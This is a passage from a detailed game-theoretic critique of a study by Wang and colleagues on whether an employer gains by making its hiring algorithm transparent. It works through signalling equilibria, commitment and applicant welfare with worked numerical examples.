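| Chance of a job at pair 3 | Without education | With education | Increase | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H type | 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.533 | 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.933 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| L type | 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.133 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.733 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

For both types, the increase in the chance of a job from an education is worth exactly its cost, so both are willing to randomise. H types have a better chance of a job in both columns. L types gain more from an education because they usually lack the proxy. An education raises the chance of a job from zero to two thirds for someone without the proxy, but only from two thirds to one for someone who has it.

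The employer must also break even on groups A and D to be willing to hire this way. Let h be the share of H types who get an education, and l the share of L types who do.

- Group A has 32(1 − h) H types and 12(1 − l) L types, and these numbers must be equal.
- Group D has 8h H types and 48l L types, and there must be three times as many L types as H types, so 48l = 24h and l = h/2.

Putting l = h/2 into the condition for group A gives 32 − 32h = 12 − 6h. So h is 10/13 and l is 5/13.

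At those shares, group B contains about 24.6 H types and 4.6 L types, so its share of H types is well above the cut-off of 0.25. Group C has fewer than two H types and almost 30 L types, so the employer rejects it. All the profit comes from group B, and it equals 24.6 × 1.5 − 4.6 × 0.5, which is about 34.6, or 0.346 per applicant. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, though probably another tipping point. For example, if slightly fewer H types got an education, group A would become profitable and more H types would give up education.

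Both types can also randomise at other costs. Solving the two indifference conditions shows that this is possible in the example whenever C_L is at most 0.75 + 0.25C_H and C_H is more than a quarter of C_L. The whole triangle of costs that Wang and colleagues assign to randomising H types meets both conditions.

### When an education counts against an applicant

In the third equilibrium at pair 3, nobody gets an education. This equilibrium exists if the employer would refuse an educated applicant, and the employer would be right to refuse if it believed the applicant was an L type. It does not exist if the employer would hire any educated applicant, because an L type would then gain 0.4 by getting an education and give up only 0.2.

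That may sound like a belief chosen to prop up the result, so it is worth putting through the intuitive criterion. The employer's most favourable response to an education is a certain job:

- An H type earns 0.8 without an education, and could get at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 with one.
- An L type earns 0.2 without an education, and could get up to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with one.

At pair 3, only an L type could gain from getting an education. Under the intuitive criterion, the employer must therefore conclude that an educated applicant is an L type and refuse them, since it would lose 0.5 by hiring one. Nobody then has a reason to get an education, so the equilibrium survives the criterion. Wang explains in the dissertation that she has the employer hire any educated newcomer so that this equilibrium will survive, but at pair 3 the criterion requires the employer to refuse them.

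The belief makes sense in ordinary terms too. When most talented people are hired without an education, anybody who gets one is probably worried about the rest of their application. *False Modesty*, a paper about when people choose to reveal good news about themselves, describes equilibria of this kind. The receiver has some private information about the sender and is sceptical of anyone who volunteers good news. Sometimes the better types keep quiet and rely on what the receiver already knows, while lower types disclose. These equilibria exist alongside one in which everybody discloses, and they survive the intuitive criterion and a stricter test called D1.

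Pair 3 therefore has three equilibria as well, but not the ones in the original analysis.

| Who gets an education at pair 3 | Employer | H type | L type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 in 13 H types, 5 in 13 L types | 0.346 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| All H types, half of L types | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Both types do best when nobody gets an education, so the paper's selection rule predicts a profit of 0.20 for the employer here. The paper's formula for the case where H types randomise would give 0.375. If the employer insisted on hiring any educated newcomer, only the other two equilibria would remain, and the rule would select the one with a profit of 0.346.

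At pair 4, an education costs an H type only 0.1, and the belief that supports the outcome without education is much weaker. If an education guaranteed a job, an H type would end up with 0.9 instead of 0.8, and an L type with 0.4 instead of 0.2. Either could gain, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither, and the employer may still take the newcomer for an L type. D1 is stricter. It attributes the education to the type that would gain under the wider range of responses the employer might sensibly make. Suppose the employer hires every educated applicant who has the proxy and some share of those who don't. An H type gains from an education if that share is above 50%, and an L type only if it is above 75%. Any share that benefits an L type therefore also benefits an H type, but some shares benefit only an H type. Under D1, the employer therefore takes the newcomer for an H type and hires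 them, and H types start getting educated.

That leaves one equilibrium at pair 4, in which all H types and half the L types get an education and the employer earns 0.45. Wang and colleagues predict the same outcome. Singling out this equilibrium depends on the stricter test, though. H types get exactly 0.8 whether or not anyone gets an education, and L types are better off if nobody does. If the intuitive criterion were the only test, a rule that favours applicants would therefore lean towards no education at pair 4 as well.

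## What applicants do when the hiring rule is transparent

Once the employer reveals the proxy, applicants who lack it know they lack it and can get it at almost no cost. Suppose nobody has an education and the employer announces that it hires people who wear glasses. The 32 H types and 12 L types who already wear them don't need to do anything. The other 8 H types and 48 L types have no chance of a job without glasses but, for now, are certain to get one with them, so they all buy a pair.

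Most of these new wearers are L types, so the share of H types among people with glasses falls from 73% (32 of 44) to 40% (40 of 100). That is the same as their share in the whole market, which means the employer can no longer learn anything about an applicant's type from whether they wear glasses.

Under a transparent rule, the proxy's original quality doesn't matter. The employer starts with the odds that any applicant is an H type, 40 to 60, and multiplies them by how many times likelier an H type is than an L type to wear glasses. Under an opaque rule, that factor is λ/(1 − λ), or 4, which raises the odds to 160 to 60. Once everyone wears glasses, the factor is 1 and the odds stay at 40 to 60, whether λ was 0.7 or 0.99. None of the profits under a transparent rule depend on λ.

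That leaves education as the only signal. Moving from group E (uneducated) to group F (educated) is worth R(P_F − P_E) to an applicant of either type, so the types differ only in the cost of education. If education is worth its cost to an L type, it is worth more than its cost to an H type, so L types never get educated unless all H types do. Both types can randomise under an opaque rule, but they can't both do so here, because applicants randomise only when the value of education equals its cost, and one value can't equal two different costs. Five of the nine combinations remain, and in three of them all applicants of the same type make the same choice.

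### Three outcomes

If nobody gets an education, all 100 applicants are in group E. Hiring them would gain 40 on the H types and lose 60 on the L types, so the employer hires nobody and earns nothing. Wang and colleagues again assume that the employer would hire an applicant who did get an education, which makes an education worth the full wage. Applicants therefore all stay uneducated only if both C_H and C_L are at least R. None of the four pairs has costs that high, but a qualification that cost H types 1.2 and L types 1.5 would have this result.

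The proxy's tiny cost causes a slight problem. If nobody gets a job, nobody has a reason to buy glasses, and if nobody buys them, they become informative again. Wang's extension with a positive cost of faking resolves this. Some applicants buy glasses, until the employer only breaks even on those who have them, and the employer hires just enough of these applicants to make glasses worth their price. The employer still makes zero profit.

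If only H types get an education, group F contains 40 H types and group E contains 60 L types. The employer hires everyone in F and nobody in E. An education is again worth R, so this outcome requires C_H to be at most R and C_L to be at least R. The employer earns θ(α + β − R), which is 0.60 at pair 1. The same separating equilibrium exists at pair 1 under an opaque rule.

If both types get an education, everyone is in group F. The H share of 40% is above the educated cut-off of 25%, so the employer hires them all. It gains 60 on the H types and loses 30 on the L types. Per applicant, that is

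θ(α + β − R) + (1 − θ)(β − R) = θα + β − R = 0.30.

Both types are willing to get educated if both costs are at most R, as they are at pairs 2, 3 and 4. The employer would hire an applicant without education only if it believed they had at least an even chance of being an H type, and it would turn them down even if it regarded them as average.

| Who gets an education | Cost to H types | Cost to L types | Employer's profit | In the example |
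|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Above R | Above R | 0 | 0 |
| H types only | Below R | Above R | θ(α + β − R) | 0.60 |
| Everybody | Below R | Below R | θα + β − R | 0.30 |

An employer who believed that any applicant with an education was probably an L type could still deter everyone from getting one, whatever it cost. But that belief is much harder to defend than it was under the opaque rule, where H types had an 80% chance of a job without an education, so someone who paid for one might well be an L type. Under the transparent rule, nobody can get a job without an education, and education costs H types less than L types.

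The formal tests give the same result. At pair 1 only an H type could gain from an education, so the intuitive criterion requires the employer to hire the newcomer. At pair 3 either type could gain, but an H type would gain if the chance of a job were above 40%, and an L type only if it were above 60%. Under the stricter D1 test, the employer therefore attributes the education to an H type, as it also does at pairs 2 and 4. Choosing the equilibrium that is best for applicants leads to the same outcome, because both types prefer everyone getting an education to nobody getting a job. A transparent rule therefore leaves much less room for argument about which equilibrium to select.

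It also makes the employer's profit very sensitive to small changes in C_L near the wage. Between pairs 1 and 2, the cost of an education to an L type falls from 1.1 to 0.95, and the employer's profit halves. All 60 L types now find an education just worth having, and the employer loses 0.5 on each of them. A further fall in the cost to 0.6 doesn't change the employer's profit.

### Why the mixed equilibria disappear

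In the two remaining combinations, one type randomises, which again requires a group on which the employer breaks even. Under a transparent rule, the market doesn't contain the right numbers of H and L types to form such a group.

Suppose some H types get an education and no L types do. Group E then contains all 60 L types. To break even on hiring from E, the employer would need it to contain 60 H types as well, but the whole market has only 40. The employer therefore rejects everyone in E and hires everyone in F, so the undecided H types all get an education if it costs them less than the wage.

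Suppose all H types get an education and some L types join them. The employer breaks even on group F when the group has three L types for every H type. With 40 H types, that would take 120 L types, but the market has only 60. The employer therefore hires everyone in F however many L types join, so all L types get an education if it costs less than the wage.

The general reason is that θ lies between the two cut-offs. When H types leave group E, its H share can only fall further below the uneducated cut-off. The H share of group F can't fall below θ, which is already above the educated cut-off. Under an opaque rule, the proxy splits applicants into groups that start on the other side of these cut-offs. Group A starts with too many H types for the employer to break even and group D with too few, so either group can reach its cut-off if the right number of people change their minds.

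If β is below 0.2, however, L types do randomise, as in the earlier case where β was 0.1.

### Revealing the features and promising the odds

So far, the employer has revealed what it looks at and then hired whoever was profitable, which Wang calls "partial transparency". Under "full transparency", the employer also publishes its hiring odds for each group and must keep to them.

Whether the employer is committed to its announcement matters more than how detailed the announcement is. In the main model, the employer may announce hiring odds as well as features, but the announcement doesn't bind it. Applicants can already work out whom the employer will want to hire, so they have no reason to believe odds that differ from what they expect.

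Wang and colleagues initially leave out commitment so that a first-mover advantage can't determine how the transparent employer compares with the opaque one, which always hires last.

### The best promise

An employer that can commit to a hiring rule wants to attract H types and keep L types out. It can't change the wage or the cost of an education in this model, but it can make an education less likely to lead to a job. Suppose it promises to hire a fraction p of educated applicants and nobody else. An education is then worth pR to both types. L types stay out if pR is no more than C_L, and H types still get an education if pR is at least C_H.

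The employer earns pθ(α + β − R), so it wants the highest p that keeps L types out. When C_L is below the wage, that is

p = C_L/R,

and its profit is

C_L × θ(α + β − R)/R.

H types still get an education because it costs them less than C_L. L types are indifferent between getting one and not, so an employer worried that they would get one could promise slightly lower odds of being hired.

At pair 2, the employer promises to hire 95% of educated applicants. Turning away 2 of the 40 H types costs it 3 in profit, but it avoids losing 30 on the L types. At pairs 3 and 4, it has to lower the rate to 60% and turn away 16 H types, which costs 24, still less than 30. At pair 1, L types don't get educated even if doing so guarantees a job, so the employer has no reason to promise less than 100%.

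| Pair | Profit without commitment | Promised odds with an education | Profit with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 95% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 60% | 0.36 |

If an education cost L types 0.45, keeping them out would mean rejecting 22 H types and giving up 33 in profit to save 30. The employer would do better to hire everyone. In general, lowering the odds pays only if

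C_L/R > (θα + β − R)/[θ(α + β − R)],

which is 0.5 in the example. Commitment never hurts the employer, because it can always promise the odds that it would have chosen anyway.

The employer could also deter L types from getting an education by hiring some applicants without one. At pair 3, it could promise to hire every educated applicant and 40% of the rest. An education would then raise an L type's chance of a job by only 60 percentage points, which is exactly what the education costs them. The employer would gain 60 on the 40 H types and lose 24 on the 24 L types it hired, for the same profit of 0.36.

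The two promises tie only because θ(α + β) happens to equal R in the example. Wang restricts her formula to markets where θ is below R/(α + β), which is 0.4 here. Above 0.4, rejecting some H types leaves the employer with less than hiring some uneducated applicants does. If 45 of every 100 applicants were H types, for example, the employer would get 0.405 at pair 3 by rejecting some of them and 0.455 by hiring some uneducated applicants.

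Wang and her co-authors were right to worry about the first-mover advantage, because an employer could also make promises while keeping its proxy secret. At pair 3, it could promise to hire every educated applicant who has the secret feature, half of the educated applicants who lack it, and nobody else. An educated L type's chance of a job would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so L types would stay out. An educated H type's chance would be 0.9, and the employer would earn 0.54, more than the 0.36 it can earn by revealing the proxy.

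An employer that can bind itself to a promise can never gain from revealing the proxy in this model, since it could keep the proxy secret and promise to ignore it. Wang's analysis of commitment doesn't cover this case, because it compares a transparent employer that can bind itself with an opaque one that can't. In practice, applicants would find it hard to check a promise about a feature they can't identify, so some promises may be believable only if the employer is transparent.

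### Why the promise is hard to keep

Suppose the employer at pair 3 has promised to hire 60% of educated applicants, and the L types have believed the promise and decided not to get an education. The employer has 40 educated applicants, all of them H types, and has promised to reject 16 of them. If it hired those 16 too, its profit would rise from 0.36 to 0.60. L types who expect this will get an education, and the employer's profit will return to 0.30.

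The employer is much less tempted to break the promise at pair 2, where it would hire two more people and gain 0.03. The promise is hardest to believe when an education is easy for L types to get, because the employer then has to turn away more good applicants. Promising to hire some uneducated applicants doesn't solve the problem, because the employer would later have to hire people it knew to be L types.

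Commitment need not involve this kind of temptation. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) analyses an institution that accepts everyone above a threshold, while people pay to raise their scores. Without commitment, a range of thresholds can be equilibria. An institution with commitment chooses the strictest of these, the highest that someone with an even chance of being a good prospect would pay to reach. Since that threshold is an equilibrium, the institution has no reason to abandon it once people have responded. The employer's 60%, by contrast, is not an equilibrium without the promise. It is closer to the result Wang cites from a 2019 paper by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, in which a decision-maker gains by committing to a rule it would later prefer to change.

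An employer might make its promise more believable by fixing the number of posts before anyone applies. With 24 posts per 100 applicants at pair 3, the 40 H types would each have a 60% chance of being hired. An L type who joined them would have a slightly lower chance, too low to justify the cost of an education. The hiring model doesn't include this option because it has no limit on posts. The employer would also still have to resist creating 16 more posts once it saw who had applied.

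How quickly each side can adapt also matters. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argued in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the side that changes its behaviour less often effectively moves first, or leads. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers write emails to get past it, and the filter's owner leads. If the owner retrains the filter every couple of hours and spammers adapt once a week, the spammers lead and have to anticipate how the filter will react.

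An education can take years, and an employer can probably retrain a hiring algorithm much faster, which suggests that the employer is naturally the follower. To lead, it would have to keep its hiring odds fixed for longer than it takes to get a degree, and reject profitable applicants in every hiring round during that time.

Zrnic and colleagues showed that both sides can prefer the decision-maker to follow. They showed this for logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, when people can change their features but not the outcome itself. In the hiring model, however, education does change the outcome, and an employer that can't commit loses 0.27 at pair 2 and 0.06 at pairs 3 and 4.

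## When the employer gains from transparency

An employer that reveals its proxy gives up information. Wang and colleagues argue that it may get something more valuable in return, because applicants who can no longer rely on the proxy have to compete on education. Their argument goes like this:

1. Under an opaque rule, H types rely partly on the proxy, so they get less education than they would without it.
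2. Once the employer reveals the proxy, everyone acquires it and it no longer distinguishes the types.
3. H types then need an education to get a job, and L types get one too if it costs them less than the wage.
4. The employer gains if the extra education is worth more to it than the lost information.

The first step is the weakest because, at the same costs, H types can get too little education in one opaque equilibrium but not in another.

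### Better separation or higher output

More education can help the employer in two ways. It can separate the types, and it can make the people the employer hires more productive. Wang and colleagues measure separation with a formula:

1 − [min(H types without education, L types without education) + min(H types with education, L types with education)] / all applicants.

The measure is the share of applicants an employer would classify correctly if it looked only at education and guessed the more common type in each group. If all 100 applicants make the same choice, the employer guesses that everyone is an L type and classifies 60 of them correctly, so the measure is 0.6. If H types get an education and L types don't, the measure is 1.

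Suppose nobody gets an education under the opaque rule. At pair 1, revealing the proxy raises the measure from 0.6 to 1 and makes the H types more productive. At pair 2, revealing it leads everyone to get an education, so the measure stays at 0.6 and the employer can gain only from higher output.

The formula leaves out the proxy, which the opaque employer can also use. An employer that guesses from the proxy alone guesses correctly for 80 applicants, the 32 H types who have it and the 48 L types who don't. Transparency raises the number of correct guesses to 100 at pair 1 and lowers it to 60 at pair 2. The abstract of the journal version mentions that the algorithm's predictive power can increase when the firm reveals it, but the employer can also profit from transparency while getting worse at telling applicants apart.

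### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the 2020 draft divides the possible education costs into seven regions and compares the employer's profit under the two rules in each. The boundaries depend on λ and the wage. In the example, they are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

| Cost to H types | Cost to L types | Educated, opaque rule | Educated, transparent rule | Better for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Above 1 | Nobody | Nobody | Opaque |
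| Below 0.2 | Above 1 | H types | H types | No difference |
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.2 | Everybody | Everybody | Opaque |
| 0.2 to 1 | Above 1 | Nobody | H types | Transparent |
| 0.2 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | Nobody | Everybody | Transparent if β > β₁ |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Some H types | Everybody | Transparent if β > β₂ |
| Below 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | All H types, some L types | Everybody | Opaque |

In the first three rows, transparency doesn't change anyone's education, so the employer can only lose by giving up the proxy. The other four rows contain pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order. Wang and colleagues advise managers to look for a causal feature that is neither too hard nor too easy to improve, so that some people improve it but not everyone.

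The first threshold, β₁, applies when transparency takes the market from no education to education for everyone. In the example, an opaque employer hires the 44 people with the proxy and earns 20 per 100 applicants. After revealing the proxy, it also hires the other 56. If they were uneducated, it would gain 8 on the H types among them and lose 48 on the L types, a net loss of 40. But all 100 hires now have an education, which adds 100β to output. The employer therefore gains if β is above 0.40. In general,

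β₁ = λ(1 − θ)R − (1 − λ)θ(α − R),

which is the loss, per applicant in the whole market, from hiring uneducated people who lack the proxy. With β at 0.5, the employer's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.30 per applicant.

The second threshold, β₂, applies when 25 of the 40 H types already have an education under the opaque rule. The employer makes all its profit on those 25, because it only breaks even on group A. Transparency adds 15 educated H types, who each bring in 1 + β, and 60 educated L types, who each lose 1 − β. These amounts are equal when β is 0.60. The general formula is

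β₂ = R − αR(1 − λ)/[λ(α − R) + (1 − λ)R].

A β of 0.5 is too low. The employer would gain 22.5 on the H types and lose 30 on the L types, so its profit would fall from 0.375 to 0.30.

In the region where the employer never gains from transparency, all H types already have an education under the opaque rule. Revealing the proxy only brings in the L types who had stayed out, and an L type is never worth the wage. In the example, these 30 L types cost the employer 15, reducing its profit from 0.45 to 0.30. The loss is smaller if β is higher, partly because more L types would already have an education. It disappears when β reaches the top of its permitted range, about 0.714.

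As the value of talent, α, rises from 1.375 to 2.5, the limits of its permitted range in the example, the threshold β₁ falls from 0.45 to 0.36 and the threshold β₂ rises from 0.45 to 0.64. When H types are more valuable, the employer loses less by hiring everyone, which lowers β₁. But the employer also needs fewer H types in group A to break even on it. Fewer H types then remain without an education in the mixed equilibrium, so the employer has less to gain from transparency, which raises β₂.

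### The same comparison for every equilibrium

The theorem compares the transparent rule with one opaque equilibrium in each region. The table below includes the other opaque equilibria and uses the corrected equilibria for pair 3. The last column shows the profit of a transparent employer that can commit to hiring odds.

| Pair | Educated, opaque rule | Opaque | Transparent | Transparent with commitment |
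|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 25 of 40 H types | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | All H types | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Nobody | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 25 of 40 H types | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 2 | All H types, half of L types | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 3 | Nobody | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 10 in 13 H types, 5 in 13 L types | 0.346 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 3 | All H types, half of L types | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
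| 4 | All H types, half of L types | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Without commitment, transparency never earns the employer more than the best opaque equilibrium at any of the four pairs. This is true for all costs the model allows. If education costs L types more than the wage but H types less, the separating equilibrium exists under both rules and earns the employer the same profit. If education costs L types between (1 − λ)R and R, there is always an opaque equilibrium in which all H types and some L types get educated, and it earns the employer more than hiring everybody. In the remaining regions, transparency doesn't change anyone's education, so it can't help.

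The theorem therefore depends on equilibrium selection wherever the employer gains from transparency. The employer could do at least as well in some equilibrium while keeping the proxy secret. Revealing the proxy can still help, because it rules out the equilibria in which the employer does badly.

### Pairs 1 and 2

At pair 1, the employer's gain from transparency is 0.40, 0.225 or zero, depending on what applicants are already doing. Wang and colleagues get the largest figure because their selection rule picks the opaque equilibrium in which no one gets educated. The gain is zero if the H types are already getting educated, because the employer has then stopped using the proxy and revealing it would change nothing.

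Transparency at pair 1 is therefore a way to coordinate the market. An employer would earn the same profit if it could persuade H types to get an education another way, perhaps by ignoring the proxy for a few years. Transparency can't leave the employer worse off than it is now.

At pair 2, transparency guarantees the employer 0.30, while the opaque rule earns 0.20, 0.375 or 0.45, depending on the equilibrium. The employer gains from transparency only if nobody would get an education under the opaque rule. If we leave aside the middle equilibrium, which is probably just a tipping point, an employer that doesn't know which outcome to expect would do better to choose transparency only if it thinks the outcome without education is at least 60% likely.

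Commitment removes this problem at pair 2, because the transparent employer then earns 0.57, more than in any of the three opaque equilibria. The comparison is uneven, though, because only the transparent employer can make binding promises.

### Pair 3 and the corrected equilibrium

For pair 3, Wang and colleagues compare transparency with an equilibrium that doesn't exist at these costs, the one in which only some H types get an education. The threshold β₂ doesn't need to change, because it is exactly the same if the comparison uses the equilibrium in which both types randomise.

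In both cases, the employer must break even on group A. An uneducated H type is four times as likely as an uneducated L type to have the proxy, and group A must contain equal numbers of H and L types. So among all uneducated applicants, with or without the proxy, there must be four L types for every H type. The equilibrium in the paper has 60 L types and 15 H types, and the corrected one has about 36.9 and 9.2.

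The employer also breaks even on group D in the corrected equilibrium, so its total profit is the same as if it hired every educated applicant and nobody else. Transparency then adds the applicants who had no education, who now get one. For every additional H type, the employer gains 1 + β, and for the four L types who come with that person, it loses 4(1 − β). It breaks even when

1 + β = 4(1 − β),

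so β must be 0.60, as before.

A direct calculation confirms this. When β is 0.60, five sixths of H types and five ninths of L types get an education in the corrected equilibrium. The employer gains 1.6 on each of the about 26.7 H types in Group B and loses 0.4 on each of the 6.7 L types, for a profit of 40 per 100 applicants. The transparent employer gains 64 on its 40 H types and loses 24 on its 60 L types, which also comes to 40. The paper's formula gives the same profit, 25 × 1.6 = 40.

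Transparency therefore still benefits the employer above β₂, but by much less than the original formula suggests. As education becomes more productive, more applicants of both types already get an education under the opaque rule, so transparency adds fewer educated applicants. At a β of 0.65, the employer gains about 0.011 per applicant, compared with 0.0375 in the paper. The gain peaks at about 0.012 and falls to zero at the upper limit of β, where the original formula gives almost 0.09. An employer would have little reason to reveal its hiring rule for a gain of one hundredth of a wage per applicant.

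The case for transparency is stronger if nobody gets an education under the opaque rule. Once the equilibria are corrected, the paper's selection rule gives that outcome at pair 3, provided the employer is allowed to refuse an educated newcomer. The relevant threshold is then β₁, so even with β at only 0.5, the employer gains 0.10 per applicant from transparency.

The correction also matters for an employer with commitment. Wang finds that, in this region, an employer whose β is below β₂ gains from transparency only if an education costs L types enough. In the example, the transparent employer's profit is 0.60 times that cost and the opaque employer's is 0.375, so the cost must be above 0.625, and at pair 3 it is slightly too low. Correcting the opaque employer's profit to 0.346 lowers the required cost to about 0.577, and the cost at pair 3 is then just high enough for the employer to gain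 from transparency.

At pair 4, the opaque employer earns 0.45, so commitment would make transparency worthwhile only if L types' costs were above 0.75. The table omits one other candidate outcome at pair 4, in which nobody gets an education. Transparency would beat this outcome, which would earn the employer only 0.20, but the stricter D1 test rules it out. Even the theorem's region where transparency never benefits the employer therefore depends on how strictly one tests the employer's beliefs.

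### Which opaque equilibrium to expect

Experiments provide some support for the idea that people settle on pooling. *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry* (Schmidt and Buell, 2014) studied decisions in which a firm knew more about its prospects than an outside investor did. The intuitive criterion predicted people's choices poorly, and the undefeated criterion did better.

George Mailath and colleagues introduced the undefeated criterion in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993) because they thought the logic of some existing tests was faulty. Roughly, the criterion requires that if an unexpected action belongs to a different equilibrium that the people taking it would prefer, the observer's beliefs take that into account. It can keep a pooling equilibrium when both types prefer it to costly separation, whereas the intuitive criterion often rules it out.

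These results make it more plausible that talented applicants would sometimes go without an education. But they don't settle what happens at pairs 1 and 2, where all three opaque equilibria pass both tests. The experiments also involved firms and investors rather than applicants and employers. Thousands of H types would have to coordinate to abandon education together, while a firm can decide on its own how to present itself to one investor.

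A real employer could look at its applicants instead of predicting the equilibrium. Wang suggests that managers use past hiring data to work out which region they are in. If nearly all the good hires have the relevant qualification, H types are not underinvesting, and the employer has little to gain from transparency. It may gain if few of them do.

But the employer couldn't learn the most important facts from the same data. When nobody has an education, it can't observe how much education adds to output, so it can't tell whether β is above β₁. It also can't tell whether L types would get an education if they had to. In the example, revealing the proxy would raise the employer's profit from 0.20 to 0.60 if L types didn't get an education, but only to 0.30 if they did. If education cost even H types more than the wage, nobody would get one and the employer's profit would fall to zero. Wang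 recommends considering the nature of the job and the qualification, since a graduate degree, for example, probably costs both types more than a bachelor's degree and gives H types a larger advantage. That would help the employer estimate the costs, but it would still need other evidence of how the qualification affects performance.

### A more accurate proxy

Wang and colleagues agree that, as one would expect, an employer with a very accurate proxy has the most to lose by revealing it when the proxy's accuracy doesn't affect who gets an education. With a higher λ, fewer of the people hired on the proxy alone are L types, so education has to add more to output to make up for losing the proxy.

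In the example, β₁ rises one for one with λ, and β₂ rises twice as fast, from 0.60 to 0.80 as λ goes from 0.8 to 0.9. At pair 2, if nobody gets an education under the opaque rule, the same increase in λ raises the employer's profit under that rule from 0.20 to 0.30, which is what it would earn under transparency. If λ is above 0.9, the employer should keep the proxy secret.

But a more accurate proxy can discourage H types from getting an education. Suppose an education costs H types 0.1 and L types 1.1. When λ is 0.8, an education is worth 0.2 to H types, so they get one, and the employer earns 0.60 under either rule.

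If λ rises to 0.95, an education is worth 0.05 to an H type, half what it costs. In the equilibrium that Wang and colleagues select, the H types give up education, and the employer hires the 38 H types and 3 L types who have the proxy, for a profit of 0.35. Under a transparent rule, H types would still get an education and the employer would still earn 0.60. The better proxy therefore lowers the opaque employer's profit by 0.25 per applicant, so the employer now has a reason to reveal the proxy.

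Even a perfect proxy wouldn't make up the loss. At λ = 1, the opaque employer would hire all 40 H types and no L types, but it would earn only 0.40 because none of its hires would have an education. This is probably the clearest illustration of the paper's argument, since the employer would do better without the proxy's information even when that information is perfect.

The result again depends on which equilibrium is selected. The separating equilibrium still exists when λ is 0.95, and H types in it earn 0.90 after paying for their education. They would earn 0.95 if they all dropped out, but one who dropped out alone would earn nothing. They seem unlikely to all drop out at once for a gain of 0.05.

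Wang and colleagues conclude that a higher λ makes transparency preferable at more combinations of costs, and they tell managers that firms are more likely to gain from it when their proxies are informative. This advice is too general. When an education costs L types more than the wage, a higher λ leads more H types to give up education, so transparency can help in more cases. But where H types had already given it up, a higher λ reduces the gain from transparency. At pair 1, the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.25 as λ rises from 0.8 to 0.95.

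The advice can be wrong when an education costs L types less than the wage. Wang and colleagues say that a higher λ enlarges the region where transparency moves the market from no education to education for everyone. With the wage at 1, the area of that region is (1 − λ)(3λ − 1)/2, which shrinks once λ passes two thirds, falling from 0.14 at λ = 0.8 to about 0.046 at λ = 0.95. The neighbouring region, where they expect some H types to get an education, grows by more than this region shrinks. But at λ = 0.95, β₁ is 0.55 and β₂ is 0.90, so a β of 0.5 is below the threshold for transparency in both regions.

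### A larger share of H types

When transparency leads the employer to hire everyone, it loses less by giving up the proxy if more of the market consists of H types, because fewer of the additional hires are L types. In the example, β₁ is 0.8 − θ, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.35 as θ rises from 0.30 to 0.45. At pair 2, if nobody gets an education under the opaque rule, the employer is indifferent between the two rules when θ is 0.30, but transparency raises its profit from 0.25 to 0.40 when θ is 0.45.

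β₂ doesn't depend on θ at all. Wang and colleagues explain this as several effects that cancel out, but the ratio at pair 3 gives a simpler reason. The employer's need to break even on group A fixes the number of L types per H type among uneducated applicants. In the example it is four to one, whether H types make up 30% or 45% of the market. Transparency brings in those applicants in the same proportion, so the value of β at which they are worth hiring stays the same too.

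When only H types get an education under the transparent rule, a larger θ increases the employer's profit but doesn't change which rule it prefers. According to Wang, θ matters in more cases with commitment, because a transparent employer that can keep L types out benefits more when there are more H types to hire.

According to the draft's summary, a firm would be better off with transparency when the share of H types, θ, is high. That holds only while θ is below R/α, which is 0.5 in the example. Above 0.5, the average applicant is worth hiring without an education. Suppose θ is 0.55 and the costs are those of pair 2. If the employer reveals the proxy, it can profitably hire everyone as they are, and applicants do best by not getting an education. The employer then earns 0.10. It would earn 0.35 by keeping the proxy secret and hiring only people who have it.

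## Which applicants gain and which lose

A transparent rule gives applicants more information, so one might expect it to make them better off. Theorem 2 in the 2020 draft by Wang and colleagues says that this depends on the cost of education. The theorem adds up all applicants' wages, subtracts what they spend on education, and compares the totals under the two rules. For the λ and wage in the example, the result is:

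| Cost to H types | Cost to L types | Better for applicants as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | Above 0.8 | Opaque |
| Below 0.2 | Above 1 | No difference |
| Any other combination | | Transparent |

Applicants as a group therefore prefer an opaque rule when education is expensive, as at pairs 1 and 2, and a transparent rule when it is cheap, as at pairs 3 and 4. The draft says that "all agents" prefer one rule or the other. Wang changed this to "the agents as a whole" in her dissertation, which is safer because the theorem only compares totals.

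### How information can hurt the people who get it

Suppose nobody has an education and a single applicant finds out that the employer favours glasses. That applicant buys a pair and is sure of a job, so the information is valuable. If everyone finds out, applicants have to compete on education instead, which costs far more than glasses, and the job still pays the same wage.

At pair 2, if nobody gets an education under the opaque rule, the employer hires 44 of every 100 applicants. The 100 applicants earn 44 in total and spend nothing. Under the transparent rule, all 100 get the job and earn 100, but they spend 73 on education, which leaves them with 27. Each applicant is still better off paying, because anyone who didn't would earn nothing.

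At pair 1, even the number of jobs falls, because the employer hires the 40 H types instead of the 44 people with the proxy. The H types also spend 16 on their education, so applicants are left with 24 in total instead of 44.

When transparency moves the market from no one getting an education to everyone getting one, 56 more people get a job. Applicants as a group therefore gain only if the average cost of an education is below 0.56. The average cost is 0.73 at pair 2, so they lose there, and 0.52 at pair 3, so they gain.

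### H types and L types

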